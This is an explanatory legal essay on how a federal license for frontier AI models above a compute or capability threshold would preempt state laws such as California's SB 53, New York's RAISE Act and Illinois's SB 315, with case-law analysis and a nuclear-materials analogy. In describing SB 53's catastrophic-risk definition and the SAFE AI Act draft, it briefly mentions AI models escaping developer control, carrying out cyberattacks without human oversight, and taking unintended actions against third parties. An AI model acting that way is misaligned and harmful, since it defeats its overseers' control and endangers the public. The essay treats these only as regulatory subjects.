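# What a Federal License for Frontier AI Would Leave to the States When It Applies Only Above a Compute or Capability Threshold

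## Preempted fields, licensing triggers and four test cases

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It is based on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Disputes about preemption arise in most large industries, including drugs, banking and air travel, and are usually about which state rules remain in force after Congress has acted.

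A federal licensing law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would probably cover only models above some threshold of computation or ability. Most AI models would fall below it, and the hospitals, banks and schools that use AI would hold no license. If a court decided that such a law barred the states from regulating a whole subject, it would have to define that subject. The subject might be the development of the licensed models, the safety of AI models of any size, or something wider that includes how models are used.

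### Three kinds of preemption

Express preemption comes from a clause in the statute that lists the state laws it displaces, so disputes in court are mostly about the clause's wording. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay on dividing authority over AI, points out that the Act did not touch state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning or the licensing of pilots. Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which preserves named kinds of state law. Even with either kind of clause, a court can still find that a federal statute displaces state law by implication. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, gives the example of *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a suit over a car without a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court found that the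 preemption clause in the federal car safety statute did not reach the claim, but held that the statute and its regulations displaced it by implication.

Conflict preemption, one of the two implied kinds, displaces a state law when nobody can obey both it and federal law, or when it obstructs the federal purpose. For example, if federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, growers could not lawfully sell any avocados there. Obstruction is harder to judge. In *Geier*, the federal regulator had deliberately given carmakers a choice among several restraint systems, and the Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags was preempted because it would have removed that choice. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal rule let carmakers choose between two types of rear seatbelt, but the Court let the state suit proceed because preserving that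 choice was not a significant federal objective. Whether a state can take away a choice that a federal rule gives companies therefore depends on why the regulator gave it.

Field preemption, the broadest kind, applies when a court concludes that federal law occupies an entire subject, either because the federal scheme is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states or because the federal interest is dominant. It displaces all state law in the field, including law that repeats or supplements the federal rules. A leading case, *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), concerned federally licensed grain warehouses. Congress had made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over them exclusive, so the Court threw out state claims about unfair pricing and unsafe elevators, even though state standards might have been stricter. The Court let stand a claim that the warehouse had failed to get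 state approval for certain construction contracts, because the federal statute did not address that subject.

Courts are reluctant to find that federal law occupies a field. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has refused to infer this merely because a federal scheme is detailed. The Court has also often presumed that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose", though it has applied this presumption unevenly.

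### Why the definition of the field usually decides the case

In a conflict preemption case, the court compares the state rule with the federal one, but in a field preemption case it decides whether the state law lies inside the federal field. If it does, the law is preempted even if it is sensible and a company could easily comply with it, so nearly all of the argument is about where the field ends.

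In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), for example, three men without authorization to work in the United States challenged their Kansas convictions for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. They argued that federal immigration law occupied the field. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it "must first identify the field", and it rejected each definition the men had offered. Their main proposal was fraud on the federal system for verifying the right to work, but tax forms are not part of that system. Extending the field to anything "relating to" the system did not help, since tax forms serve a different function. At earlier stages the men had proposed wider fields, such as all of employment verification. Those would have covered the convictions, but they would also have stopped a public school from demanding a genuine teaching certificate, and the Court did not believe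 that Congress had gone so far. The men could not define a field that was wide enough to contain their case and narrow enough to be credible.

Eight years earlier, in *Arizona v. United States*, the Court had held that federal immigration law does occupy the field of alien registration. Arizona lost on that point even though its statute punished only what federal law already prohibited. The two cases involved much the same body of federal law but differed in the field at issue.

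An AI developer who challenged a state law would face the same dilemma. Bullock observes that courts rarely, if ever, define a field broadly enough to include every state law on an important technology. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, for instance, but many state laws on nuclear power plants remain in force. A claim that a federal license occupies the whole field of "AI" would therefore probably fail. The serious dispute would be over narrower fields, which differ in the models and activities they include.

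### Compute triggers, capability triggers and licenses

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The 6 has a simple origin. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations.

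The formula is approximate. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters. Compute used for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, has to be counted separately. A statute that relies on training compute has to specify what the total includes.

A trigger is the threshold above which the federal duties apply, and most US frontier laws and bills set it at 10^26 operations. Developers can conveniently calculate a model's training compute before training begins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, but warns that regulators who use a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, because better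 training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. This growing mismatch between a fixed trigger and the models it was meant to catch is called threshold drift.

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do in tests, regardless of how its developer trained it. Congress might name a specific ability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, or a score on a general scale. Such a scale could build on the statistical framework in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which scores models and tests on a single scale so that one can compare two models that never took the same test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, considers another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text after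 the first stage of training. It leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds later, a serious omission when that later stage teaches the model to write code and solve science problems. None of these measures is available until there is a model to test, so a capability trigger is an awkward basis for licensing the start of a training run.

Preemption also depends on what the federal law requires above the trigger. A licensing requirement makes it unlawful to train or release a model without prior permission. A transparency duty leaves the developer free to act but requires it to publish or report something, such as its plan for managing severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models before policy began to converge on published safety frameworks. A state can usually require extra disclosures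 without conflicting with a federal disclosure rule, but if it forbids the release of a model that a federal agency has just approved, it contradicts a federal decision, and the argument for preempting its law is stronger.

No federal frontier licensing law exists as of December 2026, though several bills are pending. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. MONITOR is the plainest licensing scheme of the three, since it would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The article says it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, but that practice does not itself preempt state law. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Garcia* that preemption must come from the Constitution or a valid statute, and that the enforcement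 priorities of federal officers are not enough. Any claim about what a frontier license would preempt is therefore a prediction that applies settled doctrine to texts Congress has not passed.

### What it means to fall below the trigger

If Congress requires a license for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and says nothing about smaller ones, there are two ways to interpret its silence. Congress may have had no interest in regulating the smaller models, in which case the states may regulate them. Or it may have decided that smaller models should be free of regulation, in which case a state that regulates them is undoing that decision.

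The more restrictive reading comes from *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983). The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a federal decision not to regulate an area may amount to a judgment that the area is best left alone, and then it has "as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate". In 1967 the federal power regulator had concluded that it had no jurisdiction over the wholesale rates of rural electric cooperatives, and Arkansas later began regulating them. The Court still ruled for Arkansas, because the regulator had made a finding about its own jurisdiction and had not judged that the cooperatives should go unregulated, and because Congress had passed the underlying statute to fill a regulatory gap.

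Five years later, in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited this idea. Federal controls on petroleum prices had expired in 1981, and Puerto Rico then imposed its own. Oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market. The Court found no statute that made that choice, and remarked that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws". But it said that where a comprehensive federal scheme intentionally leaves part of its field without controls, a court may infer preemption, "not from federal inaction alone, but from inaction joined with action". The Court had drawn that inference in 1986 in *Transcontinental*, a natural gas case. Congress had removed certain gas purchases from the federal regulator's jurisdiction, but Mississippi still could not regulate them because the surrounding federal scheme remained comprehensive.

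Neither precedent squarely fits a frontier license. Unlike the expired oil controls, the license would be part of a federal scheme still in force, so *Isla* would not automatically leave smaller models to state regulation. But the inference in *Transcontinental* works only if the uncontrolled part belongs to the regulated field. If the field is the development of models above 10^26, a smaller model lies outside it and the inference does not apply. If the field is AI model safety, the same model is an uncontrolled part of the field and the inference becomes available. What the trigger implies for smaller models therefore depends on how broadly the field is defined.

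Congress's reason for adopting the trigger would matter a good deal to whether the license preempts state regulation of smaller models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to identify models that may be risky and to select them for evaluations and risk assessments. If Congress adopted a trigger for that reason, it would be finding that smaller models are a poor use of a federal examiner's time, not that they are safe. Statutory findings about sparing small developers from all AI regulation would instead support preemption. Without evidence of either kind, the states have the better argument because *Isla* requires a clear purpose to preempt.

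### Size of model and stage of activity

A preempted field can be limited by model size, measured in compute or capability, and by stage of activity. A developer trains or modifies a model, a deployer puts it to use in a product, service or workplace, and other people then use the result. A federal law could preempt state regulation of every stage for large models, or of development alone for models of every size.

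Federal statutes already contain boundaries of the second sort. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and the lead opinion stressed that federal nuclear authority begins only after the uranium leaves the ground. For AI, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) finds the strongest case for federal rules in model development, where costs are large and mostly up front and one model serves the whole country. Many uses of AI, such as judging mortgage applications or driving cars, fall in areas that states have long regulated. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft bill, draws a similar line. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), it would displace state rules aimed at model development for three years and leave deployment and use to the states.

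A model's public release can be called either the last step of development or the first step of deployment, so a license that attaches to release, as MONITOR's would, falls on the boundary between the two stages.

### Four test cases

Four cases cover the combinations that matter most. The figures assume a compute trigger of 10^26 operations.

| Case | Facts | Training compute | Position | Stage |
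|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A frontier model | 3 × 10^26 | Three times the trigger | Development |
| B | A model as capable as A | 3 × 10^25 | Less than a third of the trigger | Development |
| C | A hospital that deploys A | None of its own | Its model is above the trigger | Deployment and use |
| D | A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from A on 2 trillion tokens | About 8.4 × 10^22 | About 1/1,200 of the trigger | Development |

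Case A is the one Congress would have in mind. If a frontier license occupies any field at all, the state law it would be most likely to preempt is one requiring A's developer to pass a separate state safety review.

B can do everything A can but needs no license under a compute trigger, while a capability trigger would treat the two alike. Models like B exist. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

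The hospital in case C did not train the model it uses. A state might require a doctor to review the model's advice before treating a patient, and might also apply its ordinary malpractice law when the advice turns out to be wrong. The malpractice law could survive preemption even if the review requirement does not. According to the Congressional Research Service, state antitrust claims against gas pipelines survived in *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015) partly because antitrust law applies to all businesses, not just the gas industry. Malpractice law is similarly general, unlike a review rule written for medical AI.

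D was distilled, meaning that its developer trained it on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case a licensed one. Its training compute is much further below the trigger than B's, but it may have picked up some of the abilities that led Congress to require a license for A. A state that wanted to regulate D would argue that a model this small is not a federal concern. D's developer might reply that the federal government already dealt with those abilities when it licensed A.

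## State frontier laws under a federal license that does not mention them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the severe risks of frontier models. A federal license would cover much the same models, so developers would probably challenge these laws as preempted before any others.

### Three state laws with the same trigger

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a summary from Center Forward (2026). Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with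 more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, state laws of this kind use revenue only to identify "large" developers, so a small company that trains a frontier model still has the basic duties.

Catastrophic risk here means only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition does not cover biased hiring software or bad medical advice.

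The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have required outside audits. The amended Act has neither provision. Negotiators removed the audit requirement under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that the amended Act overwhelmingly converged with California's SB 53, with minor but meaningful differences. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

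Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire independent auditors to check whether they are following their own published frameworks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, duties and enforcement in the three laws as otherwise nearly identical.

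| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, filings with a new state office | Framework, disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, annual outside audit |
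| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties on a similar model |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

The later date for Illinois comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under that date, no developer will face a state audit before 2028.

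All three legislatures expected that Congress might act. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in each law that let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. California's clause covers incident reports. Its emergency services office may designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then follow it instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and breaches it also violates SB 53.

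### Four ways to define the field

Suppose Congress barred the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until a federal agency approved it, and wrote nothing about state law. A court could define the preempted field in at least three ways, or it could decide that Congress preempted no field and look only for conflicts between state and federal law.

The narrowest field is the development and release of models above the trigger. The best argument for it rests on the federal approval itself, and the closest precedent is *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1978), about oil tankers in Puget Sound. Washington State wanted large tankers to have safety features such as double bottoms and twin propellers. Federal law already required the Coast Guard to set design standards, inspect each tanker and certify that it was safe enough to carry oil. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Washington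 could not impose its own design standards, because the state was trying to keep out ships that federal officials had already judged safe. A frontier license would work similarly, since officials would examine each model and decide whether the developer could release it.

This field contains few models, but preemption within it would displace almost everything the three states have enacted, because their laws use the same trigger Congress would use and so apply only to those models. Even the states' incident-reporting requirements would be in doubt. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), another case about Washington's tanker rules, the Court struck down a state duty to report accidents because Congress had intended the Coast Guard's rules to be the only source of such duties. Whistleblower protections have a better chance of surviving, since they are closer to ordinary employment law. In *English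 v. General Electric* (1990), the Court let a nuclear worker who had reported safety violations sue her employer under state law for retaliation.

In case A, the model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the separate state safety review would be preempted. States could regulate the equally capable model in case B, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, but they would have to pass a new law, because the model is also below the thresholds in the three existing ones. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. The hospital in case C is outside the field the license regulates.

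A court could instead define the field as catastrophic risk from models of any size. On this view, Congress is concerned with biological weapons and loss of control, and uses compute only to select the models most worth examining. National security gives the argument some force, because a pathogen designed with a model from one state can kill people in every state. Even *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to preserve most state authority, makes an exception for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The three state laws mostly address those same dangers. But the proposal would confine the federal role to covered frontier systems, so it does not support extending the field to smaller models.

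The three state laws would also mostly fall under this definition. The difference is in case B, where a state could not require tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, even though no federal official would run them. Courts do not readily assume that Congress meant to leave a danger with no regulator. The Supreme Court did so in *Transcontinental*, the natural gas case, but a new license for a handful of models would not be part of a comparably comprehensive federal scheme.

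The catastrophic-risk field covers models of every size, but it does not include everything in the field of above-trigger development. A state rule requiring developers to train model A to respond safely to children would fall only in the field of above-trigger development, while a state rule on whether model B can help make a pathogen would fall only in the catastrophic-risk field.

The widest definition would cover the regulation of AI models as a whole. Its supporters could argue that a developer sells one model to the whole country and cannot sensibly train fifty versions of it, and that a federal agency that weighs a model's benefits against its risks should have the last word. Under this definition, the states could not regulate in case B. In case C, the hospital's malpractice liability would probably survive, but the review rule would be at risk.

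This argument has two weaknesses. A license that covers only a few models is weak evidence that Congress meant to regulate the whole subject alone, and *Kansas v. Garcia* shows that the Court readily rejects a preempted field broad enough to include ordinary state laws. The burden of complying with fifty different sets of rules is also still hypothetical for frontier developers. Dunne (2026) thinks the three state laws look intentionally coordinated (*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*), and MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard.

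The remaining possibility is that the federal license occupies no field at all. The best support for this reading is *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which a patient lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer for an inadequate warning. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label, but the Supreme Court let the claim succeed. It noted that Congress had known about such state lawsuits for decades and had never barred them for prescription drugs. If Congress passed a frontier license now, it would also know about SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and a court could reasonably treat its silence about them as acceptance.

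Conflict preemption would then leave the three laws mostly intact, because a developer can obtain federal approval and also publish a framework, and can meet the shorter deadline where reporting deadlines differ. Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The law gives Illinois no power to decide which models are good or bad. New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have been much more vulnerable to preemption, because the state could have used it against a model that a federal agency had just approved. Dropping the ban made New York's RAISE Act easier to defend.

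Secrecy is a more likely source of conflict. A federal agency might classify its test results and object if a state made a developer publish similar ones. SB 53 reduces this problem by letting developers redact what they must to protect national security or comply with federal law.

The clauses that let developers follow a federal standard also help most when federal law does not occupy the field. KPMG (2026) considers it unclear whether they reduce the risk of preemption. They should in a conflict preemption case, because they remove some of the duplication that a developer would complain about, but they would not in a field preemption case, because a state cannot keep its authority over an occupied field by copying federal rules. California's clause might even be preempted itself, because it makes breaching a federal standard a state offense, and Arizona's alien registration statute was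 preempted despite the same kind of overlap.

| Field | The three state laws | Case A: separate state safety review | Case B: new state rule on catastrophic risk | Case C: doctor's review; malpractice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above-trigger models | Mostly fall | Falls | Stands | Both stand |
| Catastrophic risk, any size | Mostly fall | Falls | Falls | Both stand |
| All AI model regulation | Mostly fall | Falls | Falls | Review rule at risk; malpractice probably stands |
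| No field | Mostly stand | Falls if it can block an approved model | Stands, unless federal silence is binding | Both stand |

If the federal statute does not mention state laws, the last row is the most likely outcome, because the Court is reluctant to infer a preempted field and presumes that state health and safety laws survive. *Ray* is the main obstacle, but it was a shipping case, and AI lacks shipping's long history of federal regulation. In *Locke*, the Court declined to apply the presumption because the federal government had regulated shipping since the earliest days of the Republic. If a court did follow *Ray*, it would most naturally limit the field to the models that federal officials actually examine, which is the first row.

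### When federal silence binds the states

Even without field preemption, the developer of model B could argue that federal silence about smaller models is a binding decision to leave them unregulated.

In *Ray*, federal silence preempted one state rule but not another. Washington had banned tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons from Puget Sound. The Coast Guard had no such ban, but it had authority over the size of ships there and had written local rules restricting how large tankers passed through one narrow strait. The Supreme Court concluded that federal officials had considered tanker size and chosen a milder solution. It struck down the state ban, quoting an earlier labor case to explain that the officials' failure to go further "takes on the character of a ruling that no such regulation is appropriate".

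But Washington also let tankers without the required design features enter if tugs escorted them. The Coast Guard had neither required tug escorts nor decided against them, so the Court let that rule stand until federal officials did one or the other. The Court also checked that the rule did not in effect force companies to redesign their tankers. Escorts would cost Atlantic Richfield about $277,500 a year, far less than fitting a single tanker with the required features. A court might similarly ask whether Illinois's audits in effect dictate how developers build their models. A modest audit fee would not, but an audit that no company could pass without retraining its model would be harder to defend.

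In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency's deliberate decision not to impose a requirement did not block a state-law suit. A woman had died after falling from a motorboat and being hit by its propeller, and her husband sued the engine's manufacturer for failing to fit a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. The Court let the suit proceed because the Coast Guard had found only that the available data did not justify a federal requirement, not that boats were better off without guards. The government's lawyers also told the Court that the Coast Guard did not regard its decision as preemptive. The Court distinguished *Ray*, partly because the Coast Guard must certify every tanker but not every recreational boat.

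Under a frontier license, model A would be like the tanker, because officials would have to approve it. Model B would be closer to the motorboat. Under *Isla* (1988), the oil price case, B's developer would also have to point to a statute, or an agency decision made under one, that deliberately leaves smaller models free of regulation.

The answer could change if Congress let the agency adjust the threshold, because the agency's written reasons could then matter more to the states than the number it chose. Suppose the agency considered lowering the threshold to 10^25 and declined. If it said it lacked the staff to examine more models, or that the evidence of danger was still weak, the states would remain free to act under *Sprietsma*. If it found that rules for smaller models would do more harm than good and that developers needed to be free of them, B's developer could cite *Ray* to argue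 that state rules were preempted.

### The actual proposals for federal approval

Proposals to license advanced AI predate all three state laws. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The framework set no compute threshold. The senators suggested that state attorneys general might share in enforcement, and that role suggests the framework was not meant to exclude the states from the field.

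Their next proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, did use a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have created a testing program in the Department of Energy and barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill had no preemption clause, so it is the closest real example of the silent license imagined above. But it would have required developers only to submit to testing, not to obtain a finding that their model was safe, which weakens the comparison with *Ray*. The debate in Washington at the time was about much blunter measures. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Senator Ted Cruz wanted federal rules to head off a patchwork of state laws, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a ten-year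 preemption of state regulation "too blunt".

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill does not preempt stronger state laws. They describe a licensing scheme in which independent verification organizations would do the evaluations and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee them. This structure resembles the tanker scheme in *Ray*, so if the bill were silent about the states, a developer would have a serious argument that federal law occupied the field for models above the licensing threshold.

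The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but the scheme is less clearly a license than MONITOR's. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

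When the sponsors published an outline of the proposal in November, Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it left room for states to set safeguards of their own (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in the middle of 2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028, and until then state law would supply most of the binding rules on frontier safety.

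A savings clause that lets states keep or add stricter rules largely rules out implied field preemption, because a court can hardly infer that Congress wanted no state law on the subject. Under such a clause, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would probably survive preemption even for model A, and a new state rule for model B would be easier still to defend.

*Locke* best illustrates the limits of this protection. Washington defended its tanker rules by relying on the savings clauses for state law in a 1990 federal oil pollution statute. The Supreme Court ruled against Washington, finding that the clauses, which were in the part of the statute on liability and compensation for spills, did not extend to the operation and crewing of ships. If the SAFE AI Act preserved state law only in its section on developers' liability, a company could similarly argue that the Act did not preserve SB 53's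 safety framework requirements.

The word "stronger" could also cause disputes. An Illinois audit is plainly an additional demand, but a state disclosure rule might differ from its federal counterpart without being stronger or weaker. A clause that saved all state requirements except those that made it impossible to comply with federal law would avoid the comparison. It would also prevent most of the conflict preemption that a general savings clause leaves in place. In *Geier*, the airbag case, the state claim failed even though the federal statute had such a clause. If a state banned a model approved under MONITOR, its developer would probably cite *Geier*. The state would reply that the approval was only a minimum condition for release and that Congress had expressly allowed stricter ones.

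Other negotiators in Congress have wanted the federal power without leaving states free to set stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under a statute like that, no one would need to infer that Congress had implicitly preempted the field, and the dispute would be about how many state laws the express clause covered.

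## Nuclear materials: a field with a quantity line and a starting point

No court has defined a preempted field for frontier AI, but the Supreme Court has been defining the limits of one for nuclear energy since the 1980s. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does not list the state laws it displaces, so the Court infers those limits from the structure of the federal scheme. One provision of the Act depends on the quantity of material, measured in grams, and is a close older counterpart to a compute trigger.

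### A threshold inside a federal field

Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until 1954. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors under federal license, and it gave the Atomic Energy Commission exclusive power to license the transfer, possession and use of nuclear materials. The Supreme Court said in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983) that "no role was left for the States" on those subjects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now exercises these licensing powers.

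In 1959 Congress added section 274, which allows the federal regulator to transfer some of this authority to states. Once the regulator and a state's governor sign an agreement, federal officials stop regulating certain materials in that state, and the state becomes responsible for protecting the public from their radiation. An agreement can include special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, but only "in quantities not sufficient to form a critical mass", the amount needed to sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

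The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical mass* section turns that phrase into numbers. The limit is 350 grams of uranium-235 in enriched uranium, 200 grams of uranium-233, or 200 grams of plutonium. Someone who has a mixture divides the amount of each material by its own limit and adds up the results, which must not exceed 1:

U-235 / 350 + U-233 / 200 + plutonium / 200 ≤ 1

Suppose a laboratory's license allows it to hold all three.

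| Material | Limit | Laboratory's amount | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 350 g | 140 g | 0.40 |
| Uranium-233 | 200 g | 60 g | 0.30 |
| Plutonium | 200 g | 50 g | 0.25 |
| Sum of the shares | | | 0.95 |

The laboratory is just under the line. Another 20 grams of plutonium would raise the sum to 1.05 and put the laboratory over, even though it would hold less than half the limit for each material.

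The calculation uses the amount a person is authorized to have at one site at any one time, even if the person actually holds less. A compute trigger needs a similar rule about what to add together. If a statute counted each training run separately, developers could stay below the trigger by training in stages.

A state gains authority over laboratories below the gram limits only by signing an agreement with the NRC. The governor must first certify that the state has an adequate program for controlling radiation hazards, and the NRC must find the program adequate and compatible with its own. The proposed terms must also be published in the Federal Register for public comment. California has signed such an agreement. In a state without one, the NRC keeps authority over both small and large quantities.

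Even after an agreement, the NRC must continue to regulate reactors, enrichment plants, imports and exports. It can end an agreement if public safety requires it, and in an emergency it can suspend one without a hearing if the state has failed to act. The NRC also keeps its powers to prevent the theft of nuclear material, which apply above a much lower quantity threshold. In states with agreements, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commission regulatory authority for physical protection* section applies to anyone who has more than 15 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium.

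The gram limits therefore set how much authority the federal regulator may transfer to states, and they lie well inside the field that federal law occupies. A compute trigger could work the same way. Suppose Congress gave an agency authority over the safety of AI models of every size, and let it transfer authority over models below 10^26 operations to states with adequate programs. A state would then need an agreement before it could regulate the model in case B. Without one, federal law would preempt the state's rule even though the model needs no license.

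The frontier license in the previous section differs from the gram limits because it gave the agency no authority over smaller models, so the agency had nothing to hand over to the states. To tell the two kinds of trigger apart, a court would look at what the agency can do below the threshold. If the agency can demand test results from the developer of a small model, or order the developer to stop, the trigger looks more like the gram limits.

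Model A would be in the position of a reactor, which the NRC itself must regulate. Nuclear law licenses possession and use, so a hospital like the one in case C generally needs permission from the NRC or its state to keep radioactive materials. A frontier license would cover only the developer, so it would be much weaker evidence that Congress meant to take over the regulation of users.

### A field that begins at the mill

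A uranium company mines ore, mills it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and stores the radioactive waste, known as tailings, all at or near the same site. The NRC regulates milling and tailings but not mining, because under the Act its authority begins only after the uranium's "removal from its place of deposit in nature". To control mining on private land, the federal government has to buy or seize the land.

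Virginia has the country's largest known uranium deposit, 119 million pounds of ore at Coles Hill, and has banned uranium mining since the early 1980s. A company that wanted to mine there sued, arguing that legislators passed the ban because they were worried about milling and tailings, which only federal officials may regulate for safety. When it moved to dismiss the suit, Virginia accepted this account of its motives for the sake of argument. The Supreme Court upheld the ban six to three in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), but the six justices split evenly between two opinions, so no opinion had a majority.

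Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, thought the legislators' motives were irrelevant. He wrote that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it", and Virginia had regulated mining. Examining motives might require judges to question state legislators under oath, and it could lead courts to uphold a law in one state and strike down an identical law in another. But Gorsuch accepted that courts may examine a state's purposes when it regulates something at the center of federal authority, such as building a reactor.

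Justice Ginsburg, also writing for three justices, agreed that the ban was valid whatever the reason for it, because Congress had left private mining unregulated. But Ginsburg thought Gorsuch's warnings about motive went much further than the case required. If the Act displaces state laws because of their purpose, Ginsburg wrote, it displaces only those that both apply to federally licensed activities and stem from concern about the radiological safety of those activities.

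Chief Justice Roberts and two others dissented. They agreed that states may regulate the safety of mining, but argued that states may not do so as a way of controlling milling and tailings. Otherwise, they reasoned, a state could indirectly block a federally approved facility. Roberts cited a state that had tried to do this by restricting the police, fire and garbage services a county could provide to a nuclear facility, and by removing limited liability from the stockholders of the company operating it. A federal appeals court struck those measures down.

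Six justices thus thought a state's motive could matter in at least some cases where Gorsuch would not have considered it, but a different six held that it did not matter for an activity Congress had left to the states. A SCOTUSblog analysis predicted more disputes over legislative purpose as the Court's membership changed. Ginsburg has since left the Court, as has Justice Breyer, who joined the dissent.

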